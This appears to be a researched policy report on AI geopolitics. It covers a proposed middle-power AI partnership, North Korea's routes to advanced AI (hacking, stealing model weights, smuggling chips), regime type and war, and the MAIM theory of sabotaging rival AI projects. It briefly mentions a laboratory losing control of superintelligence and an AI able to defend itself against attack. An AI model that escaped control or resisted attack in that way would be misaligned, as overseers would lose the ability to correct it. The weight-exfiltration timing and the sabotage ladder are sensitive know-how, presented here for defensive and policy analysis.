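Abecassis and colleagues want to prevent two harms. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks "dependency", in which the supplier could copy its data, cut off its access or build foreign values into its public services. Foreign customers lost access in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A country that avoids foreign models risks "weakness", as others pull ahead in science, industry and war.

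The case for pooling money is simple. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same for one country as for twenty. Members would share that cost, perhaps in proportion to their means, as members of the physics laboratory CERN do. The blueprint projects these costs for the leading developers:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
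| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories" that should each have over 100,000 AI chips by 2027. This sum is roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028, and a frontier company needs more than one cluster and many training runs. The projections may also be low, since Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the blueprint's figure for that year.

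The partnership would start far behind in computing power. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. Abecassis and colleagues do not expect the partnership to match American spending. They propose that it put staff in a few central sites, share the cost of expert-labelled data, and try to compete through new methods and reliability, which banks and hospitals might pay extra for.

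They also hope to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This figure overstates the talent now available, because it includes people like a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California. Such a person might return for the right project but currently works for a competitor.

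A cheaper alternative is to download open-weight models. By the blueprint's estimate, some of them are only three months behind the best closed models, and Moonshot's free Kimi K3 has since come close too. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can forbid military use, and that security agencies will probably stop companies from publishing models once the models become dangerous enough. If they are right, middle powers will lose their supply of free models when they need it most, and building a replacement from nothing would take years.

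### Who could block, cheat or lose out

Under WAICO's agreement, no single country could veto a decision. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the council must first seek consensus. It can then decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, if at least two-thirds of all members attend. If all 29 signatories joined and voted, any ten could block a decision, but if only 20 attended, 14 votes could be enough to pass one. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, however, so China might at first have only two partners. WAICO can also accept money from companies if the council approves, which could give Chinese AI firms some influence.

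Ryan wants a body with broad membership to certify dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, but he doesn't say how it would vote. If it relied on the Security Council for enforcement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, the United States, China and Russia could each veto enforcement against themselves and their friends. That would be a serious weakness, since two of them are the countries that most need restraint.

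Washington could slow the middle powers' project by refusing export licences for advanced chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that the plan assumes continued access to such chips, and that in practice this means American ones. ASML's machines would give Europe something to bargain with, but neither side could use its leverage without hurting itself.

Cheating is mainly a problem for Ryan's plan, the only one of these with limits that a country would gain much by evading. A hidden data centre in the United States or China would do more damage than one in a small country. WAICO's members would have little to cheat on, because it covers only civilian AI and none of the functions that Magliveras lists involves inspections. Any state can join if the council approves, so North Korea could apply without giving up anything. In the middle-power partnership, a member could pass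 shared model weights to its own army or fail to guard them. Every extra country with access would also give North Korean hackers another target.

Countries outside both blocs would gain most from Ryan's plan if it worked, because they would help write rules against disasters they could do little to prevent alone. WAICO offers them less protection but helps them sooner. Kenya or Indonesia can accept Chinese training and weather warnings and still buy American models, at least until one supplier makes them choose.

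The blueprint would most help countries rich enough to join. Poorer countries would still have to buy or borrow their AI, though from three suppliers instead of two. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership of countries with different interests would find it harder to withhold its technology. But everyone would lose if a third frontier programme made the race faster. The partnership is meant to set an example of responsible development, but it also aims to match and perhaps overtake the frontier, so its managers would be as tempted to skip tests as their rivals in California and Beijing.

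## Could North Korea obtain advanced AI?

North Korea almost certainly cannot build advanced AI, but it could probably run a good model built by someone else, and one of its hacking groups has already been practising with published models. A weak state can get powerful AI in five ways: build it, download a model a company has published, steal the weights of a private one, rent or smuggle chips, or get help from a stronger ally. For North Korea, building is hopeless at present and downloading is easy, so most of the uncertainty is about whether it could steal weights, obtain chips or get an ally's help.

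### Thirty years of small-scale research

In 1998 North Korean programmers produced Eunbyul, a program for the board game Go that later won computer tournaments in Japan. Other early projects dealt with practical problems such as forecasting air pollution, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 survey by the analyst Hyuk Kim. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have started AI courses since 2018. One company sells phones that recognise faces and voices, and another advertises surveillance cameras that use the same kind of AI.

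The most military-focused paper Kim found dates from 2022. Two researchers trained a program to fight simulated battles using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It earned rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. These rewards suggest that the program was built for small artillery fights, a much narrower task than that of the AI strategist Amodei worries about.

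For 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Kim also searched an international database for about 800 technical terms. Between 2017 and 2023, North Korean researchers published 161 papers that might involve AI, which put the country 145th in the world, level with Togo. China published about 860,000. The North Korean count is too low because the database leaves out the country's own journals, including the one that printed the battle simulation, but no plausible correction would put North Korea near the leaders.

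North Korean researchers co-wrote papers with researchers at 45 foreign universities and institutes, although a 2016 UN resolution prohibits scientific cooperation with the country. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors. Some of the joint work was harmless or barely about AI. One paper, written with a scholar at an American university's campus in South Korea, was about reading printed Chinese characters.

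In November 2025, the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a research centre funded by the South Korean government, described North Korean programs for recognising faces, following several moving objects, imitating speech and analysing accents, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). North Korean researchers had designed them to work with little power and data. In a second report, in June 2026, INSS concluded that several of these tools probably now work, according to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter HRF. INSS inferred this from university publications, so it is better evidence of what researchers can do than of what the police or army use.

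North Korea's hardware is old, and most of it dates from 2016 to 2018 or was smuggled in second-hand. Ground News (2026) mentions Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips. Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, names the card as the RTX 2700, probably a slip for the RTX 2070, a gaming card Nvidia launched in 2018.

### The weapons Kim says use AI

Kim Jong Un has made AI a priority for his armed forces, and in February 2026 the ruling party's congress adopted a decision on military AI. In May he watched tests of several weapons, including a cruise missile with a range of 100 kilometres. State media said the missile used AI for navigation and guidance. In September he toured munitions factories and called for more AI in offensive and defensive weapons, according to a Kyodo report in the Bulgarian press, *И Северна Корея ще внедри изкуствен интелект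 в оръжейната си промишленост*.

On 3 October, Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, announced the test of an intermediate-range missile that supposedly uses AI to change course at low altitude, as VietNamNet's *Tên lửa đạn đạo tầm trung AI của Triều Tiên* (2026) reported. The same month, Kim Jong Un ordered that AI get top priority in unmanned weapons and demanded "absolute superiority" in drones, according to Lebanon24's *كيم يطلب تفوقاً مطلقاً في المسيّرات ويضع الذكاء الاصطناعي أولوية عسكرية*.

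State media are a reasonable source for what Kim has ordered, since he wants his officials to hear it, but a poor source for whether the weapons work. South Korea's military detected launches in May and October, but the claims that AI guided the cruise missile in May and the larger one in October rest on North Korea's word alone. IBTimes UK's *AI Weapons Era Begins in North Korea* adds that state media often mix working weapons with ones still in development.

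Outside analysts think the claims may be true in a modest sense. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification, quoted in UNIAN's *Північна Корея випробовує ракети з ШІ, призначені для сучасної війни*, expects that the May missile combined an improved version of the existing digital guidance with automatic target recognition. Bruce Bennett of RAND told The Korea Daily, in *Not just nukes*, that people and AI may well have shared control of the drones North Korea tested in September 2025. He doubted that a country under sanctions could get enough electronics to build such drones in large numbers.

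Even if every claim were true, it would be little evidence that North Korea could obtain advanced AI. Software that picks out a tank in a camera image can run on one small chip, and engineers have known how to write it for years. A country can therefore have dangerous AI-guided drones without any prospect of obtaining a frontier model.

### Hackers, fake employees and $12.8 billion

North Korea is known to have gained more from AI in crime than in weapons. Thousands of its citizens pose as foreigners to get remote IT jobs and send their wages to the regime. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes workers who use chatbots to write their CVs and provide live subtitles during job interviews. Some also alter their voices or faces. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people who could not write basic code were using AI to pass technical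 interviews and then to do the work.

The hackers use AI for similarly ordinary jobs, such as writing convincing emails and finding bugs in their malware. The clearest example of the hackers making money with AI is the FaceStealer campaign, which used fake video and fraudulent online meetings to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, according to a US Justice Department announcement reported in The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026).

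TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on 30 October 2026, attributes about 100 thefts to North Korea since 2017. These thefts brought in $7.4 billion in 2026 alone. For the whole of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported a figure of $2.02 billion from the security company CrowdStrike. Most of the 2026 money came from one theft on 29 October, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

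Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it had also blamed for a $1.5 billion theft in 2025. Two private companies that trace cryptocurrency had reached the same conclusion within a day. Kim Yo Jong denied it. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "We don't know if it's North Korea", but he gave no evidence against the FBI's finding.

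The attackers in the Binance theft tricked an employee with a fake job interview, then used that employee's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two engineers' machines, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). If a company gives an AI tool wide access to its systems, an attacker who gains control of the tool may get the same access.

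### Building a frontier model

Electricity is a serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had 946 megawatts of IT power. South Korean government estimates put North Korea's electricity generation in recent years at roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average output:

25,000,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 2,850 MW

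Colossus 2 would therefore use about a third of North Korea's electricity, not counting cooling. Nobody outside the country knows precisely how much electricity it generates, but the share would be 41% if it generates 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year and 28% if it generates 30 billion. The rest would have to supply 26 million people and the country's factories, mines and railways.

Money is also an obstacle, but a smaller one since the Binance theft. American authorities and private companies have frozen more than $2.7 billion of the $7.4 billion stolen by the end of October, which leaves less than $4.7 billion. The table compares these sums with the 2026 costs that Abecassis and colleagues projected in their plan for a middle-power laboratory, and with Amodei's higher estimate.

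| | Cost | Share of 2025 thefts ($2.02 billion) | Share of 2026 thefts not frozen ($4.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $1.1 billion | 54% | 23% |
| One leading training run, Amodei's estimate | $5–10 billion | 248–495% | 106–213% |
| One leading computing cluster | $5.7 billion | 282% | 121% |

On the lower estimate, North Korea stole enough in 2026 to pay for four frontier training runs. But launderers take a cut, and the regime also wants the money for missiles. It also cannot count on another theft like the one from Binance every year, and one computing cluster would not be enough.

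The bigger problem is that the money cannot easily buy what a laboratory needs. A frontier cluster contains hundreds of thousands of chips, and North Korea can neither make them nor buy them openly. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a Korean study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, lists energy, hardware and data among the country's limits. Data is short because the country's networks are closed to the outside world. Hackers abroad could download data, but it would be much harder to produce hundreds of engineers who have trained large models.

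North Korea has the money and electricity for a more modest project, such as training a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months at the end of 2024. The same number of H100s, a similar chip, would cost about $64 million and need less than 3 megawatts. The same result probably takes fewer chips now, because training methods keep improving.

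This would make little sense, though, because North Korea would be putting all that effort into a model about two years out of date when it could download a better one for free. It may not even want to compete. NK Insider notes that official speeches and articles treat AI as a tool of national development and show little interest in producing a rival to ChatGPT.

### Running a published one

Running a model mostly takes memory, because the computer has to hold all the weights. Each weight takes up one byte, or half a byte if the user accepts slightly worse answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion weights, so each fills about 500 or 1,000 gigabytes, depending on the version. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the smaller version, and 16 can hold the larger one, with some room left for the calculations.

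Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They use about 21 kilowatts, roughly 1/45,000 of what Colossus 2 uses, and fit into two servers, which would fit in the back of a van. Moonshot's newer K3 is larger and needs proportionally more chips, but North Korea, which stole $7.4 billion in ten months, could still afford the hardware.

A patient user could make do with an older server with ordinary memory. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights to produce each token, or piece of a word, so a computer running the half-byte version must read 16 gigabytes from memory per token. An older server can read about 200 gigabytes a second, which limits it to at most 12 tokens a second. A hard problem that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 14 minutes. That is too slow for a busy office but usable for one scientist with a difficult question.

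North Korea's hackers have already set up systems of this kind, though probably with much smaller models. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported its findings from servers belonging to Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korean military intelligence. Kimsuky had installed three programs for running published models on its own machines, and had connected one of them to a collection of files so that the model could answer questions about the documents. It also had tools for transcribing recorded speech, which could help it sort through stolen calls and meetings.

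Running a model privately has an obvious advantage for spies: no company can see what they ask it or close their account.

Genians judged that Kimsuky was still learning. The hackers had saved Korean blog posts about getting started with machine learning, and Genians found no sign that they had trained or even adapted a model. This is good evidence about one group's servers, but more skilled groups may have got further and left fewer traces.

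The small number of chips is still a major limit, because two servers cannot run anything like the millions of copies in Amodei's "country of geniuses". If 16 H100s could run 100 AI agents, a million agents would need 160,000 chips, which would cost $5 billion and use about 7% of North Korea's electricity. Downloading a model would give North Korea a few hundred capable assistants, which would help its hackers and weapons scientists but would not let it outthink the United States.

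### Stealing the weights of a private model

North Korea could get a better model by stealing one than by downloading one, and its remote workers make theft a practical risk. According to 38 North, some of them look for jobs at AI companies, and some have permission to steal their employers' technology. In a single day, one worker interviewed with an AI organisation and drew interest from about 20 other companies, all offering jobs in AI development. North Korean military intelligence has reportedly set up a new AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers, and the unit could use the technology these workers steal.

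The Binance theft also shows how patient these hackers can be. They first targeted a Binance engineer in June. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. They returned through another employee in September, got into the engineers' machines, and waited nine days before taking the money.

Nine days would be long enough to copy a large model. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take 93 days and would be much easier to notice. A laboratory can set such a limit without knowing who might try to steal the weights.

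Stolen weights would be harder to recover than stolen cryptocurrency. Investigators froze well over a third of the Binance money, but they couldn't freeze a copy of a file in Pyongyang. But a stolen model is useless without enough chips and engineers who can work out how to run it, whereas thieves can sell cryptocurrency as it is.

The known cases of North Korean theft involve cryptocurrency, military secrets and employers' technology. 38 North describes none in which North Koreans took a frontier model's weights. Those weights ought to be better protected than an ordinary company's code, but Binance presumably thought its wallets were well protected too, and hackers still stole from them.

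North Korea would not need to steal a model itself. If another government's hackers or a disgruntled employee put a private model on the internet, North Korea could download it.

### Renting or smuggling chips

Hyuk Kim warned in his 2024 survey that cloud computing could undermine sanctions, which mostly restrict physical goods. A customer anywhere with an internet connection can rent H100 chips by the hour. To do this, North Korea's workers would have to convince a company that they are somebody else, which they already specialise in doing. 38 North reports that they have got past identity checks on online platforms, at first without using deepfakes.

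At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting sixteen H100s for a year would cost about $420,000, and DeepSeek's training run would cost about $8.4 million. That run would also require 2,048 chips for two months, and a new customer with unclear finances who asked for so many should attract attention. It is hard to imagine North Korea renting a frontier cluster under a false name. Cloud companies can also cut off a customer at any moment, so rented chips are a poor choice for anything the regime depends on.

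North Koreans can also pay to use a frontier model. Experts at a South Korean conference said that universities in the North use ChatGPT for research and that it helps train hackers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*. Such access is probably the closest North Korea gets to the frontier today. But the company that runs the model can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close accounts.

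North Korea would keep control of any chips it smuggled in. The INSS findings suggest that so far these have been mostly old and second-hand. North Korea could probably get a few dozen modern chips if it wanted them, because it shares a long border with China, where smuggled Nvidia chips are already traded. A hundred thousand would probably be much harder to get, since they would be worth about $3 billion and smugglers could sell them to Chinese companies instead.

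### Help from Russia or China

North Korea and Russia signed an agreement on 19 June 2024 to work together on science and technology, including AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Since October 2024, North Korea has sent more than 16,000 soldiers to help Russia in its war against Ukraine. South Korean intelligence thinks these soldiers have gained practical experience of drones and electronic warfare. Hong Min also sees signs of Russian help in North Korea's newer attack drones, such as better optical guidance.

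Russia's help is valuable, but it doesn't lead to advanced AI. Russia has no AI lab near the frontier and must evade sanctions to buy good chips for itself. It can teach North Korea how to fight with cheap drones, which is probably what Kim wants most from it now.

China's known cooperation with North Korea is modest, though it could do far more. The most active Chinese partners in Hyuk Kim's data were universities in the north-east, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology. Some are on an American blacklist because of their links to the Chinese army, but Kim found no sign that the joint research had direct military uses.

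A secret decision in Beijing to supply chips would leave few traces in academic journals, so this evidence can't rule one out. But China is short of advanced chips and would be giving them to a neighbour it does not fully control. For now, Chinese companies help North Korea mainly by accident, through the models they release. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China's DeepSeek AI model* pointed out that the model gave Pyongyang a basis for developing its own.

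### What is within reach

| Ability | What it takes | Can North Korea get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces, voices and simple targets | Old consumer chips and published methods | Yes, its researchers already work on this |
| Fake identities, better fraud and help with code | A chatbot account or a small published model | Yes, its hackers and workers already do this |
| A private copy of a model a few months behind the frontier | A published model and a few dozen modern chips at most | Yes, while companies keep publishing such models |
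| A private copy of a frontier model | Stolen or leaked weights, a few dozen chips and skilled engineers | Only if a laboratory loses the weights |
| A million AI agents working at once | Perhaps 160,000 modern chips | Not without a great deal of help from China |
| Training a frontier model | Several huge clusters and hundreds of experienced researchers | No |

A biological attack needs the fewest chips of the dangers described at the start. North Korea's biological weapons programme seems to lack genetic engineering skills, which a capable model stripped of its safeguards might supply if its advice were good enough. The model could run slowly on one old server, so keeping chips out of the country would do very little to prevent this. Developers would have to protect private weights and test models for such abilities before publishing them.

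At the other extreme, overturning nuclear deterrence would require a lead in AI. North Korea would not gain that lead even by stealing the world's best model, because the original owner would still have the model and thousands of times as many chips to run it on.

North Korea's abilities will still grow as other countries' models improve. If published models stay only months behind private ones and somebody develops advanced AI, North Korea could be running a version of it within a year or so without stealing anything. The North Korean government has little influence over whether that happens. It depends mainly on a few companies in China that publish their best models, and on the officials in Beijing who could stop them.

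## Would a dictatorship with advanced AI make war more likely?

A dictatorship with advanced AI might attack its neighbours, or threaten to, because AI had improved its chances of winning. Its rivals might also attack it first because they feared what it would soon be able to do. The ruler's character matters a great deal in the first case but much less in the second, because rivals could just as easily attack a democracy that was pulling ahead.

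Nobody has fought a war over advanced AI, so the evidence comes from how dictatorships have used ordinary armies and how countries have behaved after building nuclear weapons.

### Which dictators start conflicts

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether the regime was civilian or military. She then examined pairs of countries, year by year from 1946 to 1999, to see which one first threatened or used force against the other.

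| Type of regime | Who can restrain the leader | Example | Starts conflicts, compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian party officials | China after Mao | About as often |
| Junta | Military officers | Argentina in 1982 | More often |
| Boss | Nobody; the leader is a civilian | Saddam Hussein's Iraq | More often |
| Strongman | Nobody; the leader is a soldier | Idi Amin's Uganda | More often |

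Party officials and military officers can both remove a leader who starts a foolish war, but party officials tend to be sceptical of using force, while officers are readier to see it as a solution. Bosses and strongmen, the two personalist types, have nobody to fear at home if a war goes badly. Many of them also took power by violence, which may have taught them that it works.

North Korea is a boss regime. According to a short University of Wisconsin–Madison profile, *Jessica Weeks*, Weeks spoke to members of the American intelligence community while they were working out how to contain North Korea. Kim Jong Un inherited his position, so the point about violent men taking power doesn't apply to him, but nobody around him can safely tell him to stop.

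These results are better evidence about harassment than about full-scale war, because a conflict in this kind of data can be as small as a threat or a seized boat. They also don't prove that the type of regime causes the fighting, since countries with dangerous neighbours may be more likely both to fight and to end up under military rule.

The finding about machines matters most for China, the one autocracy that could take the lead in AI. It is reassuring only while party officials can still restrain the leader. Xi Jinping has already weakened that restraint, and in 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms. If AI took over much of the work of ministers and generals, a Chinese leader would need them even less. China, which has the world's second-largest economy, could then become a boss regime, and Weeks's results would give its neighbours reason to worry.

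### What happened when new countries got the bomb

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that a few more nuclear states would make the world more peaceful, because nuclear weapons make the possible damage from a war so great and so obvious that even a small chance of retaliation should stop an attack. A ruler only has to be "sensitive to costs" to see this, not wise. Idi Amin slaughtered Ugandans, but he quickly stopped goading Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. Waltz also thought that radical governments soon become cautious abroad, because stronger states punish them if they don't.

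The best-known reply is by Scott Sagan. Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, accepts that nuclear war would be irrational but doubts that governments act as single rational minds. Large organisations follow routines and protect their own interests, and armies are no exception. Stable deterrence has three requirements:

1. Nobody launches a preventive war while a rival is still building its weapons.
2. Each side's weapons can survive an attack and strike back.
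3. Nobody uses the weapons by accident or without permission.

Sagan thinks armies will often fail to meet these requirements unless civilians control them firmly, and many new nuclear states lack that control. Some dictators also promote officers for loyalty rather than competence because they fear a coup.

No two nuclear states have used their nuclear weapons on each other, which supports Waltz. The record of smaller conflicts is less comforting. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz, 2009) used statistical models and case studies to compare countries by how long they had owned the bomb. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to answer a military challenge with force or threats, and their opponents were more likely to do the same. The effect reversed the longer a country had owned the bomb. Horowitz measured how countries respond once a dispute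 has begun, so his result doesn't show that new nuclear states start more disputes.

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, looked at every international crisis from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states were less willing to use violence, but the weapons had little effect on how many crises occurred.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and the two countries fought a limited war. *South Asia's Unstable Nuclear Decade* (2009) argues that the bomb encouraged Pakistan's aggression by protecting it from all-out Indian retaliation. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) questions whether this explanation holds in general. It finds that new nuclear states seem to get into more conflicts because they start to care about more places, rather than because the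 bomb lets them attack stronger countries that lack it.

With only about ten cases, nobody can be very sure. But new owners seem more likely to get into dangerous small confrontations than to start a large war, and the early years seem the most dangerous.

### North Korea since 2006

North Korea has not started a war since it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Its deadliest attacks on South Korea in that time were the sinking of a warship and the shelling of an island in 2010. In 2015 landmines maimed two South Korean soldiers, and the two sides exchanged fire across the border before reaching an agreement. North Korea blew up an empty liaison office in 2020 and flew drones over the South in 2022.

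The violence was worst early on and then declined, which fits Horowitz's finding quite well. But nuclear weapons may not be the reason. In 2010 Kim Jong Il was ill and preparing to hand power to his son, and North Korea probably had few usable nuclear weapons.

North Korea's attacks were at least as deadly before its first nuclear test in 2006 as after it. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968. Its agents killed 17 South Koreans in a bombing in Burma in 1983 and destroyed an airliner with 115 people on board in 1987. The United States and South Korea didn't retaliate with force for any of these attacks, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. North Korea therefore had some protection from retaliation long before it had nuclear weapons, and the added protection of those weapons didn't make it obviously more violent.

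The largest change came in 2024, when North Korea sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia. Nuclear weapons may have made Kim feel safe enough to send some of his best troops abroad, or he may simply have wanted Russia's money and technology.

Overall, Kim looks much more like the ruler Waltz described, who weighs the consequences of his actions, than like a madman. He takes risks but has avoided those that could end his rule.

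### Where AI differs from the bomb

Waltz's optimism depended on features of nuclear weapons that AI mostly lacks. He thought the bomb's slow spread was fortunate because it gave countries time to learn the weapon's limits. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eight decades, but anyone can download a published AI model within a day. AI also keeps changing, so a country that had adjusted to one generation of models would soon face another. The dangerous early period that Horowitz found might therefore never end.

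A missile can hit its target without defeating the other side's missiles, so one side's better missiles don't make the other side's useless. Waltz contrasted this with the battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete in 1906. Drones and cyberweapons do have to defeat enemy drones and cyberweapons, or at least the defences against them. Better AI could therefore give its owner a real chance of winning, whereas better missiles would only have added to the stalemate.

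AI is also harder to observe than nuclear weapons. Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test, and a government that wants to deter its enemies benefits from telling them about its bomb. But a government that finds a flaw in an enemy's software has to keep it secret, or the enemy would fix it. Each side may then misjudge the other's strength, and Waltz thought such uncertainty causes wars.

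Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has many uses short of war, which is the difference that matters most for North Korea. Waltz thought nuclear blackmail rarely works, because few people believe a government would destroy a city, and risk its own destruction, over a modest demand. But a government can use AI every day to steal money, break into networks or shut down a hospital's computers, and the victims may not know whom to blame. North Korea already makes billions from this kind of crime, so it would probably use better AI to do more of it.

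Waltz thought that states could stay radical abroad in only two cases: if they were "overwhelmingly strong", or if their actions didn't damage the vital interests of nuclear powers. North Korea's hacking and theft may fall under the second case, so his argument doesn't imply that they would stop. A borrowed model and a few dozen chips would not make North Korea overwhelmingly strong, but a large and lasting lead in AI might make a country that strong. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect restraint from China, or from the United States, if it had such a lead.

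### Why rivals might strike first

Two governments that know war is destructive should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes can't. One reason is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, which is known as the commitment problem.

Suppose two states, A and B, disagree over something worth 1 to each of them. If they went to war now, A would win with probability 0.7. If they went to war later, after B had improved its AI, A would win with probability 0.3. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

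| | Value of war to A | Value of war to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| War later | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

Once B is strong, it can get 0.6 by fighting, so it won't honour any deal that gives it less. A can therefore keep at most 0.4 later. Attacking now is worth 0.6 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides would be better off with a permanent deal that gave A 0.7 and B 0.3. B would sign it today, but A knows that B would break it later. They go to war even though neither government is bloodthirsty or mistaken about anything.

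In general, A attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 0.4 and the combined cost is 0.2, so A attacks. If war cost each side 0.25, attacking now would be worth only 0.45 to A, while B would honour a later deal worth up to 0.55, so A would wait. Nuclear weapons raise the cost much further, which is why a preventive war against a nuclear power is so unattractive.

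The example leaves out what B could concede today. Suppose B gave A everything in dispute until the balance of power shifted, then left A with 0.4. If w is the share of the total value that comes before the shift, A would accept when

w + 0.4 × (1 − w) ≥ 0.6

which is true when w is at least one third. If the shift takes many years, B has plenty of time to buy A off. If it takes a few months, B may have too little to offer. A sudden jump in AI would therefore be more dangerous than gradual progress, even if both ended in the same place. B could also offer something that slowed the shift itself, such as inspections or limits on its chips.

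The history of nuclear programmes fits this reasoning. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries with and without nuclear programmes and found that the closer a state comes to getting the bomb, the more likely others are to attack it, especially over territory. Once the state has the bomb, the risk falls sharply, though not below the risk for countries that never tried. Beardsley and Asal also found that countries with weapons programmes get into more crises.

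Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country could do much in return. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but didn't, partly because a war would have devastated Seoul.

Waltz thought preventive strikes made little sense, because the country under attack could restart its programme, and the attacker would have to keep striking or occupy it. This is even more true of AI, since bombing a data centre doesn't destroy a copy of the model stored elsewhere. Sagan replied that military officers may favour such strikes anyway. Their training makes them expect war sooner or later, so they would rather fight while they are ahead, and they leave the aftermath to politicians.

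Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same logic to AI, and think preventive war is especially plausible if the rival can't credibly promise restraint. The target would probably be China or the United States, since a weak state with a borrowed model wouldn't shift the balance of power much. China's leaders might reasonably doubt an American promise, because the next president could break it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

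A government that feared a rival's AI might sabotage it instead of going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

One argument starts with a state whose rival is rushing to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, the state has good reason to disrupt the project. The rival knows this, so it should see that a bid for dominance would probably fail and not attempt one.

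Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on a rival's developers.
2. Secret sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

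They think the lower steps would usually be enough. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer might not realise that sabotage caused its model's disappointing results. Protecting a project would be much harder than sabotaging it. A huge underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders could still damage it.

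Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this standoff already exists by default, but that to keep it stable, governments would have to make clear what they would sabotage and how far they would go. Governments should also build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. The researchers see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification, not as a permanent arrangement.

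The earlier example shows MAIM's advantage over preventive war. If A could use sabotage to keep its chance of winning at 0.7, it could expect a deal worth about 0.7 without fighting, compared with 0.6 from a war. But if the sabotage failed and the balance shifted, A would get at most 0.4. Even if sabotage cost nothing and carried no risk of retaliation, it would have to work at least two times in three to do as well as attacking now.

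There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. The Stuxnet computer worm, an earlier case that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had many more a few years later. An AI developer could recover faster than Iran did if it kept copies of its code and weights.

MAIM has a deeper problem with timing, because it requires a government to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about research it can't fully see. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment for something everyone would notice, such as a missile attack. But a laboratory might make its most important AI advance by finding a better algorithm, without putting up a new building that satellites could photograph. A government might therefore attack a harmless project, or wait too long and face an AI that could defend itself.

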